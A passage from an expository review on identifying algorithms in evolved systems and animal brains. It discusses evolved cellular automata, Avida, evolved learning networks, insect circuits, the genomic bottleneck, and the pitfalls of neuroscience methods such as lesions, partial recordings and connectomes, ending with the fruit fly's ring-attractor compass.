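The researchers had saved the ancestors, so they could also trace the mechanism's origin. An ancestor in generation 8 already produced checkerboards on some rows. Changing the entries in its rule that let the pattern spread did not affect its score, so the checkerboard had no use yet. In generation 17, the same change reduced the score on difficult rows from 59.5% to 54%, so what began as a by-product had become useful. One generation later, a boundary that had been drifting to the right stopped moving, so neither black nor white had an advantage, and the score rose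 to 69.1%.

This is unusually good evidence for a recognisable algorithm because it combines a simple mapping with interventions and numerical predictions. The evolved rule also behaves much like one that Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin had designed earlier to study reliable computation.

Yet only 3% of the runs found the strategy. *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) takes this as a sign that good rules are very hard for a genetic algorithm to find. *Resource Sharing and Coevolution in Evolving Cellular Automata* shows that the method of selection matters too. One method let the starting rows evolve along with the rules and gave rules extra credit for solving rows that few others solved. More than 30% of runs then produced a high-scoring rule, compared with none without the extra credit.

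### Logic functions in Avida

Intermediate steps were even more important in Avida, a computer world of programs that copy themselves. Copying errors act as mutations, and programs that copy themselves faster become more common. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues gave programs extra running time for performing any of nine logic functions. The most difficult function, "equals", is the reverse of exclusive-or and gives 1 when its two inputs are the same.

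The programs had only one logic instruction, "nand", which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. It takes at least five nands to compute "equals" from inputs $a$ and $b$. One way is

$$n = \mathrm{nand}(a,b)$$
$$x = \mathrm{nand}\big(\mathrm{nand}(a,n),\ \mathrm{nand}(b,n)\big)$$
$$\mathrm{equals} = \mathrm{nand}(x,x)$$

where $x$ is exclusive-or. A program also needs instructions that fetch the inputs, move the results around and deliver the answer. Every population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but perform no logic.

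| Functions that earned extra running time | Populations that evolved "equals" |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| "Equals" and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 |
| Only "equals" | 0 of 50 |

No particular simpler function was essential, but some of them had to be useful for "equals" to evolve. The populations in the last row failed even though, on average, they tried out more different programs than those in the first. Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that rewarding the steps towards "equals" had biased the experiment. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. That is a fair answer, but the experiment can't show how often natural environments provide such steps.

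In 3 of the 23 populations that evolved "equals", the function depended on a harmful mutation in the previous step. In the population studied most closely, the first program to perform "equals" had 60 instructions. Removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. The mutation immediately before "equals" appeared had removed the program's ability to perform nand and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, "equals" disappeared as well.

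The 23 populations evolved different programs for the same function, which seemed to need between 17 and 43 instructions. The figure of 17 is suspicious because the shortest program the researchers could write had 19. Some of the evolved program's instructions could replace others, so removing them one at a time didn't reveal every instruction it used. For the same reason, experiments that switch off one part of a brain at a time can miss parts that the brain uses.

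Lenski and colleagues identified the instructions each program needed but didn't translate the programs into readable algorithms. Avida's organisms are made of computer instructions, so evolution was certain to produce programs of some kind. Because brains aren't made of computer instructions, the experiment is better evidence that selection can build complicated functions than that it will build them as recognisable algorithms.

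### Evolving the ability to learn

In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, Miconi (2021) evolved recurrent networks that learn during their lifetimes, unlike the automata and Avida's programs. Each network has 70 units and inherits two numbers for every connection, one for its initial strength and one for how much experience can change it.

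A network's life consisted of 400 trials of one task. In each trial it received two signals in succession, each 0 or 1, gave an answer and got feedback on whether the answer was right. Either answer could be correct for each of the four possible pairs of signals, so there were 16 possible tasks. Miconi used 14 of them for evolution. He held back the task of judging whether the two signals match ("equals" with a delay) and its reverse. Networks that did well in their last 100 trials had more influence on the next generation.

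Before evolution, the networks learned very little about the withheld task. After 1,000 generations they could learn it within a lifetime, although none of their ancestors had encountered it. When Miconi repeated the experiment with connections fixed for life, the networks learned neither the training tasks nor an easier withheld task. The frozen networks of 2016 had learned bandit tasks through their activity alone, but networks this small couldn't learn the whole range of tasks that way.

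Miconi supplied the rule for changing connections, which is close to a standard method of reinforcement learning, and evolution produced the conditions under which that rule works well. It would therefore be too strong to say that evolution invented a learning algorithm. The evolution was also only loosely like natural selection, because the program combined the scores of 1,000 mutated copies into an estimate of the gradient. The new task was also closely related to the old ones. As for how the networks solve it, Miconi could decode from their activity whether the signals matched, but he found no obvious structure in the evolved connections.

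Evolution can also prepare a network to learn without improving its performance at birth. In simulations from 2026, each network trained briefly with gradient descent before selection, but its offspring inherited its weights from before this training. After 2,000 generations, the evolved networks could balance a pole at birth for only about 5 of a possible 1,000 time steps, no better than untrained networks. On a second task, learning the attributes of plants and animals, 4,000 generations brought no improvement at birth either. But when the evolved networks trained on that task with gradient descent, they needed 148 passes through the data instead of 1,597.

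The faster learning might not be due to selection. Every generation added a little random noise to the weights. Over 4,000 generations, noise of that size would move a typical weight by about 0.6 even without selection, whereas the ordinary networks started with weights between −0.1 and 0.1. Larger starting weights can speed up gradient descent on their own. Ruling this out would require comparing the evolved networks with networks that had the same mutations but randomly chosen parents.

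### Natural systems described as algorithms

Biologists rarely have a complete set of ancestors, so they have to start with the finished organism. Several have noticed that what it does resembles a procedure from computer science, often a distributed algorithm, in which many individuals act without central control. *Costs of task allocation with local feedback* explains how researchers apply this idea to insect colonies. They give every simulated worker its own copy of an algorithm, then prove how quickly the colony can divide up its tasks. Such a proof shows what a colony could do with that algorithm, but not whether real ants use it.

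The bristles of a fruit fly are a well-known example from development. Each bristle grows from a precursor cell, which prevents its neighbours from becoming precursors. In the end, no two precursors touch, and every other cell touches at least one. Computer scientists call this a maximal independent set and use it to choose local leaders in a network. In a row of five cells, the second and fourth would form such a set, but the first and fifth would not, because the middle cell would have no precursor next to it.

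Afek and colleagues (2011) turned the fly's solution into an algorithm for computers. In each round, every undecided processor sends a one-bit signal with a probability that rises over time. A processor that signals while its neighbours are silent becomes a leader, and its neighbours drop out. If two neighbours signal at once, both remain undecided. Unlike earlier fast methods, this one doesn't require processors to know how many neighbours they have. In the award profile *International Society for Computational Biology Honours Gunnar von Heijne and Ziv Bar-Joseph*, Bar-Joseph, who worked on the study, said the method takes a bit longer and called this "the trade-off".

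The comparison gave computer scientists a new algorithm that may be useful in wireless sensor networks. Biologists learned less from it, since they already knew that precursors inhibit their neighbours. Selection produced the procedure without any learning.

The fly's sense of smell led to a similar exchange. Hashing gives every item in a large collection a short tag so that a computer can search the collection more quickly. If the search is for similar items, their tags should be similar too. Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha (2017) argued that the fly tags odours in this way. About 50 kinds of input feed some 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells, each of which adds up roughly six inputs chosen more or less at random. Inhibition then silences all but the most active 5%, and the remaining 100 or so cells form the odour's tag. Doubling the strength of every input would double each total, so the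 same cells would be the most active and the tag wouldn't change.

Standard methods for similarity search usually compress the data, whereas the fly's circuit expands it about fortyfold before selecting the most active neurons. When Dasgupta and colleagues tested the fly's method on standard datasets, it found similar items more accurately than a conventional method. Again, the result was new mainly to computer science. Earlier studies had already described the fly's wiring and sparse activity, and hashing offered an explanation of their function. The researchers also suggested that other brain regions with a similar layout might work the same way, which experiments could test.

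The comparison between ants and the internet added less. A harvester ant is more likely to leave the nest to look for seeds when other foragers are returning quickly with food. Similarly, a computer sending a file over the internet speeds up while acknowledgements keep arriving and slows down when they stop. Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012) modelled the ants' feedback and reproduced the rates at which they left the nest. But engineers had already been using the internet method for decades, and field experiments had already shown that ants respond to returning foragers. The resemblance is also quite general, because many systems adjust their activity to feedback. The match would be closer if ants also followed the specific rules that computers use to cut their sending rate.

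Comparing several algorithms for the same behaviour is more informative. *A distributed algorithm to maintain and repair the trail networks* does this for turtle ants, which follow trails through the forest canopy and must find another route when a branch breaks. One algorithm, RankEdge, reliably finds a single path. Another, Weighted, does better if the ants don't all have to use the same path, though its paths may be long. The researchers favour RankEdge because turtle ants seem to settle on one short path. The two algorithms perform about equally well when there is only one possible detour, so an experiment would need a more complicated network of branches to distinguish them.

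### What the genome can specify

The Kenyon cells also show how genes can build a useful circuit without listing its connections. A short rule such as "take about six inputs at random" can wire any number of cells. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that most animal behaviour depends on wiring rules in the genome rather than on clever learning algorithms.

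He points out that many animals are competent too soon after birth to have learned much. Spiders are ready to hunt from the start, and a colt can walk within hours. In a more controlled example, closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and young raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

Selection should often favour such inborn skills. If one species is born with 98% of its adult ability, and an otherwise equal competitor is born with 50% and needs a month to learn the rest, more of the first species will survive the month and breed. Learning is worthwhile when it eventually leads to a better result, especially if conditions change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

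A genome can't specify a large brain connection by connection. Zador estimates that the human brain has $10^{11}$ neurons with at least $10^3$ synapses each. To name one neuron among $10^{11}$ takes about 37 binary digits, so a complete list of connections would need

$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

The human genome has about $3 \times 10^9$ letters and can store at most two bits in each, or $6 \times 10^9$ bits in all. That is about 600,000 times too little to list the connections in a human brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and some 7,000 synapses, so a similar list would take only about 60,000 bits. The worm's wiring is largely the same from one individual to the next.

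Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck" and thinks it favours wiring rules that work in many situations, which would fit with evolution's bias towards simple structures. The calculation doesn't show that most behaviour is innate, because in a large brain the details that the genome leaves out could come from experience, chance or repeated use of a few rules. Evidence for innate behaviour has to come from newborn animals and from experiments such as the one with foster mothers.

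Some of the disagreement is about the word "learning". Machine learning researchers use it for any process that extracts patterns from data and stores them in a network's weights, while neuroscientists use it for a lasting change in behaviour caused by an individual's experience. Zador suggests that supervised learning, which trains a network on correct answers, could just as accurately be called "supervised evolution", because training has to supply both what an animal inherits and what it learns.

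A trained network and an animal might therefore run the same algorithm even though only the network learned it. Selection and learning can also both shape a single circuit. Place cells in the hippocampus are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Young rats form a map of such cells the first time they explore an open space outside the nest, which suggests that they inherit the ability to make maps. If so, the rat learns each map from the place it explores but doesn't learn the procedure for making maps. To find out whether an animal learned a procedure, researchers need to know what it can do before the relevant experience, which they can't infer from its resemblance to a trained network.

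## Why algorithms are hard to read from animal circuits

The researchers who dissected trained networks had nearly complete access to them. Animals offer much less.

| | Trained network | Living animal |
|---|---|---|
| Connection strengths | All known exactly | Known for few pairs of neurons |
| Activity | Every unit | Usually hundreds to tens of thousands of neurons, out of about 70 million in a mouse |
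| Repeating a run | Identical each time | The animal moves, tires and learns between trials |
| Untrained control | The same network with random weights | A different animal with a different brain |
| Interventions | Any value in any unit | Mostly silencing or exciting groups of cells |

Even with complete access to a small XOR network, researchers could not rule out thousands of explanations of how it worked. Neuroscientists also usually can't check whether a plausible result is correct, because they don't already know how the circuit they are studying works. Several groups have therefore tested the methods on systems whose workings they already knew.

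### A computer chip as a laboratory animal

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in several early home computers. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the wiring between its 3,510 transistors. A simulation based on this map could run video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of them, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours.

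Neuroscientists often damage part of a brain to see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent to a chip running three games. They forced each transistor in turn to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first picture of each game. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one. Disabling any one of the rest, a little under half of the total, made no difference.

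No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game, although the usual reasoning would label some of the 186 as Donkey Kong transistors and others as Space Invaders transistors. Each transistor belongs to a circuit that does something simple, such as adding two digits. If only one of the three games uses that circuit while it loads, the circuit's transistors will seem specific to that game. A fourth game that used the same circuit would show that the label is wrong. Jonas and Kording thought the experiment would have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation, but it is very hard to find a task that makes an animal's brain do only one thing.

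The other methods produced results that looked like neuroscience findings. Some transistors switched on more often when the chip had just drawn a pixel of a particular brightness, much as some neurons in the visual system respond more to certain images. But none of the five examples shown had a direct role in setting the brightness. Average activity in different parts of the chip had rhythms similar to brain waves, but these were just a by-product of the computation. The researchers also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but finding those signals reveals little about how the chip processes information.

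Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing at Case Western Reserve University, agreed that more data would not be enough, but objected in Communications of the ACM that brains and chips are "not really comparable". He argued that one group's failure with a chip doesn't mean that a whole field with specialised tools and theories will fail with the brain. He compared neuroscience to astronomy before Newton, when people had plenty of data on how the planets moved but no theory to explain why.

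Jonas and Kording accept that we should be cautious about generalising from a processor to a brain. Neurons are slower than transistors, receive far more inputs and work in parallel on a much larger scale, and brains evolved rather than being designed by engineers. Yet many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time, and researchers can run any experiment on it. *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* adds that brains and computers are under some of the same practical pressures, such as the need to economise on parts and to change one function without disrupting others.

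The objection is stronger for some methods than for others. Chips are brittle, so 44% of the transistors were indispensable to every game, whereas few single neurons in a large brain matter that much. The activity of single neurons may also be more informative than that of single transistors, if Whittington and Dorrell are right about the effects of saving energy. They point out that place cells and grid cells look very similar when researchers reduce their activity to a few overall patterns. The individual cells clearly differ, which led researchers to propose that place cells support memory while grid cells represent features that many spaces share. A general-purpose chip is a particularly hard case for studying single units because the same transistors serve every program.

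The experiment therefore shows that these analyses can produce familiar-looking results without revealing an algorithm. It is less informative about cases where researchers already have an algorithm in mind. Jonas and Kording note that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have looked for one.

### Recording only some of the neurons

Many brain areas have to keep a running total, for example of the evidence for turning left. A single neuron's activity fades quickly, so the circuit must hold the total for longer than any of its cells could alone. There are two well-known ways to do this.

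One is feedback. Suppose a unit with activity $z$ receives an input $u$ and also excites itself through a connection of strength $w$:

$$\tau\frac{dz}{dt} = -z + wz + u$$

Without the feedback, the activity fades with a time constant of $\tau$, say 10 milliseconds. With it, the time constant becomes $\tau/(1-w)$, so a strength of 0.99 stretches it to a full second. A whole network can do the same along one direction of its activity. The total is then a position on a line, and if a small disturbance pushes the activity off the line, it soon returns. Neuroscientists call this a line attractor. (An attractor can also be a single state or a ring of states.)

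The other way is to pass the signal along a chain of units, none of which excites itself. If each unit holds the signal for 10 milliseconds, a chain of 100 can hold it for about a second. Later units add up what has passed along the chain to produce the total.

Neuroscientists usually can't see which of these a circuit uses, so they often fit an artificial network to their recordings and analyse that instead. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested this practice on simulated circuits of both kinds in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024). They recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a standard model with five internal variables to each recording. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both contained a line attractor, although only one of the circuits had one.

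The error was large by the field's own measure. Researchers compare the longest time constant in the fitted model with the second longest:

$$\text{line attractor score} = \log_2\frac{\tau_1}{\tau_2}$$

A score above 1 means that the longest time constant is more than twice the next longest, which counts as evidence for an approximate line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so the longest time constant was more than 64 times the next longest.

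We can see where the false attractor comes from in a simple case, a very long chain of neurons in which we record only the last 25. The first recorded neuron gets its input from an unrecorded one. Qian and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the fitted model gets the connections among the recorded neurons right but replaces the missing input with a connection from the first recorded neuron to itself. The model must have a long memory, and with so few units it can only get one through feedback.

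When the simulated circuit was a line attractor, the method usually found it even with few neurons. A line attractor in a fitted model is therefore weak evidence that the circuit has one, because the method can report one whether or not it exists. Three other common fitting methods also found attractors or cycles that weren't there, and adding units to the model to represent the unrecorded neurons didn't solve the problem. Researchers have used models of this kind to argue that a line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state. They may be right, but the simulations show that a good fit isn't enough to establish this.

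Recording more neurons helps. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) concludes by calculation that if researchers sample neurons extremely sparsely, their reconstruction can be far from the truth even when they already know the equations the circuit follows.

### Inferring connections from activity

With complete recordings, we might be able to infer the connections by testing which parts' activity predicts the activity of others. Jonas and Kording tried this on the chip with Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. The method correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers when the chip ran Pitfall, and it falsely detected communication between two independent parts of the chip when it ran Donkey Kong.

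The signals on the chip were averages over whole regions, but even detailed data can lead to wrong conclusions about wiring. In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, Das and Fiete (2020) simulated networks with known wiring and gave several inference methods unlimited data from every cell. The methods still tended to infer connections between neurons that were strongly correlated but not connected.

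If neuron A drives both B and C, then B and C will be active together. Good methods are supposed to attribute this to A instead of inferring a connection between B and C. Das and Fiete found that they may fail to do so when neurons behave differently from the assumptions built into them.

We can see why with three neurons. Suppose A's activity is 0, 1 or 2, and both B and C respond with its square:

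| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |

A method that assumes straight-line relationships can't map 0, 1, 2 exactly onto 0, 1, 4. But it can predict C perfectly from B, so its results show a connection from B to C and none from A to C. Both conclusions are wrong, and more data would only make them look more certain.

Every model of a real neuron is partly wrong, so some errors of this kind are unavoidable. They are worst in strongly connected networks, where many cells are active together. Das and Fiete suggest suppressing the network's activity with a simple input and analysing the data from that unusual state, because the cells are then less correlated. This requires intervening in the circuit, which has its own difficulties.

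### When silencing one part disrupts another

An animal can lose an ability as soon as an experimenter silences part of its brain, even if that part does not perform the ability. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy et al., 2015) reports an example in adult zebra finches, which sing a song they learned when young. The song fell apart when the researchers briefly silenced a small brain area called Nif, but when they destroyed Nif permanently, the song recovered by itself within days.

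Nif sends signals to HVC, another area that controls song. When Nif suddenly went quiet, HVC's activity became abnormal too. After a permanent lesion to Nif, HVC's activity returned to normal at about the same rate as the song did, probably because neurons adjust their own excitability when their input changes. So HVC seems to need steady input from Nif to work properly, but it can produce the song without whatever information Nif supplies. Similarly, rats' learned movements suffered when the motor cortex was temporarily inactive but recovered after permanent damage to it.

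Lesions therefore gave the better result here, but they don't always. An animal may recover because another part of its brain has taken over a job that the damaged part used to do. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* discusses whether a region still counts as "necessary" if the symptoms last only until the surviving circuits adapt. The answer depends on what we want to know. To find the algorithm that a healthy animal uses, we need to know what the region did before the damage, which recovery alone doesn't show.

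Removing one part at a time can also mislead researchers about systems that can't adapt. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a small network to play Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, more than twice the score of random play but far below a person's. Silencing one particular unit hardly changed the score, but leaving the unit in place and cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. The first result suggests that the unit is unimportant, while the second suggests that it is vital. Presumably the unit does harm when it works without that connection, which is worse than not having the unit at all.

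To deal with this, Fakhar and Hilgetag removed parts in many combinations and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member of a team contributes. For example, suppose the score is 100 with either or both of two parts, and 0 with neither. Removing one part at a time doesn't change the score, so both look useless. But if we start with neither and add them one after the other, the first raises the score by 100 and the second adds nothing. Each part's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two possible orders, which is 50. By this measure, the unit that had seemed unimportant was the most influential in the network.

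The drawback is that a system with 20 parts has more than a million combinations, so Fakhar and Hilgetag tested a sample of 1,000 orderings. Nobody could do this to an animal, and even in the network it only ranked the parts by importance. They had to study the top-ranked unit's connections to find out what it did.

### Many circuits for one rhythm

Crabs and lobsters have a small group of neurons that makes the stomach muscles contract in a regular rhythm. Three types of neuron fire in a fixed order. The strengths of the connections between them can differ considerably from one animal to another, even though the circuit is small and its output regular.

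In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested how exact these strengths have to be. They simulated the circuit with three model cells and seven synapses, combining 150 sets of cells with 135,000 sets of synapse strengths to make 20,250,000 versions. About 450,000 of these, or 2.2%, produced a rhythm within the range found in real animals. Some of the successful versions had almost indistinguishable activity despite having very different cells and synapses.

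Different combinations of strengths in a circuit can produce the same behavior, which biologists call degeneracy. An average over several animals can therefore be misleading. Suppose a circuit works only if two of its strengths multiply to 4. One animal has strengths of 1 and 4, another has 4 and 1, and both circuits work. The average strengths are 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply to 6.25, so a model based on the averages would fail.

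Despite degeneracy, the animals may still use the same algorithm. If we describe the stomach circuit as three types of cell that take turns, all the successful versions do the same thing, and only the physical details vary. This helps the search for the same algorithm in a brain and an artificial network, since their connection strengths wouldn't have to match. But we couldn't tell which connection strengths matter by measuring them in one animal, even perfectly.

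Larger brains may also perform a task in ways that differ at a higher level. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes how researchers hoped to identify the regions necessary and sufficient for each human ability by combining brain scans with studies of brain damage. They had to revise this aim when it turned out that different brain systems can produce the same behaviour. Those systems might well use different algorithms.

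### Responses that change over weeks

To test whether a brain uses an algorithm, researchers first have to identify the neurons that represent its variables, but which neurons do so may change over time. *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex* (Driscoll et al., 2017) followed neurons in mice for a month while the animals steered through a virtual maze. The mice had already learned the task and performed it steadily. On a single day, the link between each neuron's activity and the task was mostly stable, but over weeks many neurons that had carried information about the maze stopped doing so, and others started.

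Schoonover and colleagues (2021) measured a similar change in part of the mouse brain that processes smells. On any given day, they could use the activity of a mouse's neurons to tell which odour it was smelling. But a decoder trained on the first day became steadily less accurate, and after 32 days it did little better than guessing. This gradual change is called representational drift.

Some of the apparent drift in neural responses could come from small changes in how the animals move or sniff. Real drift makes it harder to get the kind of evidence used for artificial networks. A network with frozen weights always responds the same way to the same input, so researchers can find a variable one day and overwrite it the next. In a drifting circuit, they may have to find the variable again before they can overwrite it.

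In the maze study, individual neurons changed roles, but the activity of the whole population had similar statistical properties every day. The algorithm may therefore stay the same even as drift changes which neurons carry it out. But researchers who fit a new mapping every day have more freedom to find whatever algorithm they are looking for, so they should at least keep the type of mapping fixed.

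### What a wiring diagram adds

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system, or part of one, and the synapses between them. Researchers can see the synapses under an electron microscope, so they don't have to infer connections from activity. A connectome also rules out many explanations. If an explanation requires one neuron to act directly on another through a synapse, and the map has no such synapse, the explanation is wrong or needs an extra step.

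Biologists have had an almost complete map of the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986. The system is tiny, yet we still can't predict everything the worm will do. The map shows where the synapses are, but not how strong they are or how each neuron responds to its inputs. It also leaves out neuropeptides, chemical signals that can drift from one neuron to another without a synapse.

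In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi and colleagues (2023) measured how signals spread between neurons. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in the worm's head while recording the others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results differed from predictions based on the wiring. Some neurons affected others with no direct connection between them, sometimes in less than a second. In mutant worms that release fewer neuropeptides, some of these effects disappeared. The measured signals also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy.

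Maps of larger nervous systems have improved quickly. In 2024 Dorkenwald and colleagues published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In a 2025 preprint, Berg and colleagues mapped the complete central nervous system of a male, including the nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS Consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which contains more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses. The consortium had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same tissue while the mouse watched films, so it could compare wiring with function cell by cell. However, the sample is well under 1% of the mouse's brain, and its edges cut off many long connections.

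Such maps, usually combined with recordings, have helped researchers explain several circuits in the fly. A map on its own is less useful, as the microprocessor showed. In *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), Jonas and Kording used a program to sort transistors from part of the chip into types by their connections. The program found groups that a computer engineer would recognise, such as transistors that store a digital state, and the paper presented this as a success. Three years later, the same researchers called the result "superficially impressive" and said that it left them nowhere near an understanding of the processor. The map had been essential for building the simulation, but the simulation didn't explain how the processor worked.

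In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) simulated a network and trained a second one to imitate it. The second network had the same synaptic weights as the first but had to learn the properties of its individual neurons. Even with the same wiring, the two networks' internal activity often differed. When the researchers added recordings from a small share of the first network's neurons, the second network's activity came to match the first's. Qian and colleagues had found that recordings from a few neurons can suggest the wrong mechanism, so wiring and recordings seem to be much more useful together than either is alone.

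### Experiments that separate rival explanations

Researchers can make up for limited access by choosing interventions for which rival explanations predict different results. Hu and colleagues discuss an example from Li and colleagues (2016), who studied how mice remember which movement they are about to make. During a short delay before the movement, neurons in the front of the cortex on both sides of the brain are active in a pattern that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain the pattern alone, the two sides might hold backup copies for each other, or each might need the other to maintain it.

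The researchers briefly silenced one side or both, and watched what happened when the silencing ended. The three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | After silencing one side | After silencing both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Each side works alone | The silenced side has lost the pattern | Both have lost it |
| Each side can restore the other | The silenced side recovers it | Both have lost it |
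| Each side needs the other | Both have lost it | Both have lost it |

The pattern came back quickly after the researchers silenced one side, but when they silenced both, it had not returned by the end of the delay. This fits the second explanation. The two-sided test also makes it unlikely that a separate brain area was storing the pattern independently, because such an area could have restored both sides.

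The problem that Otchy and colleagues identified applies here too, since silencing part of the cortex may disturb the areas connected to it. But such a side effect would more easily explain a loss than a recovery, so the quick return of the correct pattern on one side is the more convincing part of the result. We can learn from it how the two halves of the system are organised, but not the steps by which the neurons hold the pattern.

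Interventions can also test the models that researchers fit to recordings. Qian and colleagues recommend them for any supposed attractor, because if activity returns to a line, it should do so after an experimenter pushes it away. They describe an experiment in which O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues used light to disturb activity in the motor cortex of monkeys. Models whose connections could produce only a few overall patterns of activity correctly predicted a fast return to those patterns, which models with unrestricted connections did not readily predict. It is less clear how precisely an experimenter would have to aim the disturbance to tell a line attractor from a chain.

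Another approach is to restrict the model from the start with what is known about the wiring. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tried this on a simulated zebrafish, where the researchers could check the model against the true circuit. A model without restrictions largely missed the important input that one group of neurons receives from another. It relied instead on feedback within the receiving group, much as feedback had taken the place of missing neurons in the models of Qian and colleagues. When the researchers pushed the unrestricted model's activity to an extreme, it oscillated in a way the true circuit did not.

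They then gave a second model a list of which neurons in the first group connect to which in the second. The list didn't include the strengths of the connections or whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. The model recovered both, and it closely followed the true circuit after the same disturbance. A connectome supplies this kind of list. However, the simulated fish contained only what its programmers put into it. A real fish also has neuropeptides and other signals that don't appear in the list, and the test can't show how much they would matter.

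Such trial runs take few resources compared with animal experiments, and they can reveal problems even in a very small system. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) uses a single simulated neuron, based on equations from 1952 that describe how a nerve cell fires. The cell's voltage depends on hidden variables that control the flow of charged particles through its membrane. The researchers trained models on the neuron's voltage and input current, then checked whether the models had recovered the hidden variables and the rules for how those variables change. They found that recovering the variables does not establish that a model has the right mechanism.

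## Animal circuits whose algorithm has been identified

Despite these difficulties, neuroscientists have identified the algorithms of a few animal circuits fairly well. Whittington and Dorrell point out that the successes tend to involve simple, well-defined computations. An animal that tracks its direction, for example, only has to add up its turns. In each of the cases below, someone had also proposed an algorithm before anyone understood the circuit, which helped because researchers could then look for particular parts.

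### The fly's compass

A fruit fly can keep track of its direction in the dark. If it has a heading $\theta$ and turns at a speed $\omega$, its heading a short time $\Delta t$ later is

$$\theta(t+\Delta t) = \theta(t) + \omega(t)\,\Delta t$$

Turning at 90° per second for half a second changes the heading by 45°. To track heading over successive turns, the brain has to store the current heading and shift it by the angle of each turn.

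In the 1990s theorists proposed that rats do this with a ring attractor. Each neuron in the ring stands for one direction, and a "bump" of activity, spread over a few neighbouring neurons, marks the current heading. Every neuron excites its neighbours and inhibits the whole ring. In a simplified version, the activity of neuron $i$ at each step becomes

$$r_i \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; r_i + R\,r_{i-1} + L\,r_{i+1} - \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_j r_j\Big)$$

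Here $R$ is how strongly neurons excite their right-hand neighbours, and $L$ is how strongly they excite their left-hand neighbours. Both are ½ when the animal is still.

Suppose three adjacent neurons have activities of 1, 2 and 1, and the rest are silent. The total is 4, so every neuron receives inhibition of 1. The middle neuron gains ½ from each neighbor and loses 1, so it stays at 2. Each outer neuron gains 1 from the middle one and loses 1, so it stays at 1. The silent neurons next to these three gain only ½ and lose 1, so they stay silent. Local excitation sustains this bump of activity, while broad inhibition stops it from spreading and suppresses any weaker bump elsewhere.

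If $R$ rises to ¾ during a turn and $L$ falls to ¼, the same calculation changes 1, 2, 1 into 0.5, 2, 1.5, which moves the bump a quarter of the way to the next neuron. When $R$ and $L$ return to ½, the bump stays in its new position, so the ring has added the turn to its earlier total.

The fly's "compass neurons" are physically arranged in a ring, in a doughnut-shaped part of its brain. Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) held a fly's head still under a microscope while it walked on a ball, and saw a single bump of activity in these neurons. According to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, the bump follows the fly's turns, even in darkness, and persists when the fly stops moving. Kakaria and de Bivort (2017), in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, list other signs of a ring attractor in the same recordings. For instance, when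 two landmarks competed, the bump locked onto one and only occasionally switched to the other.

*Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* attributes the shifting mechanism to a second population of neurons, which carries signals about turning speed and moves the bump. Green and colleagues (2017) stimulated these neurons, and the bump moved in the predicted direction. When they blocked the neurons' output, the compass no longer tracked the fly's heading properly in the dark.

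Kim and colleagues (2017) replaced the circuit's heading by using light to excite compass neurons at a different place on the ring. The original bump disappeared, and the circuit maintained the artificial bump and moved it much as it would a natural one. This resembles experiments in which researchers copy a state from one run of a network into another, and it is strong evidence that the bump stores the heading rather than just reflecting it.

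Wiring maps later confirmed the main connections. *A unified mechanism for innate and learned visual landmark guidance* describes how compass neurons excite their neighbours through cells called PENs, with separate PENs for the two directions, and inhibit one another through cells called Delta7. They also form a loop with a third type of excitatory cell, which my simplified ring leaves out.

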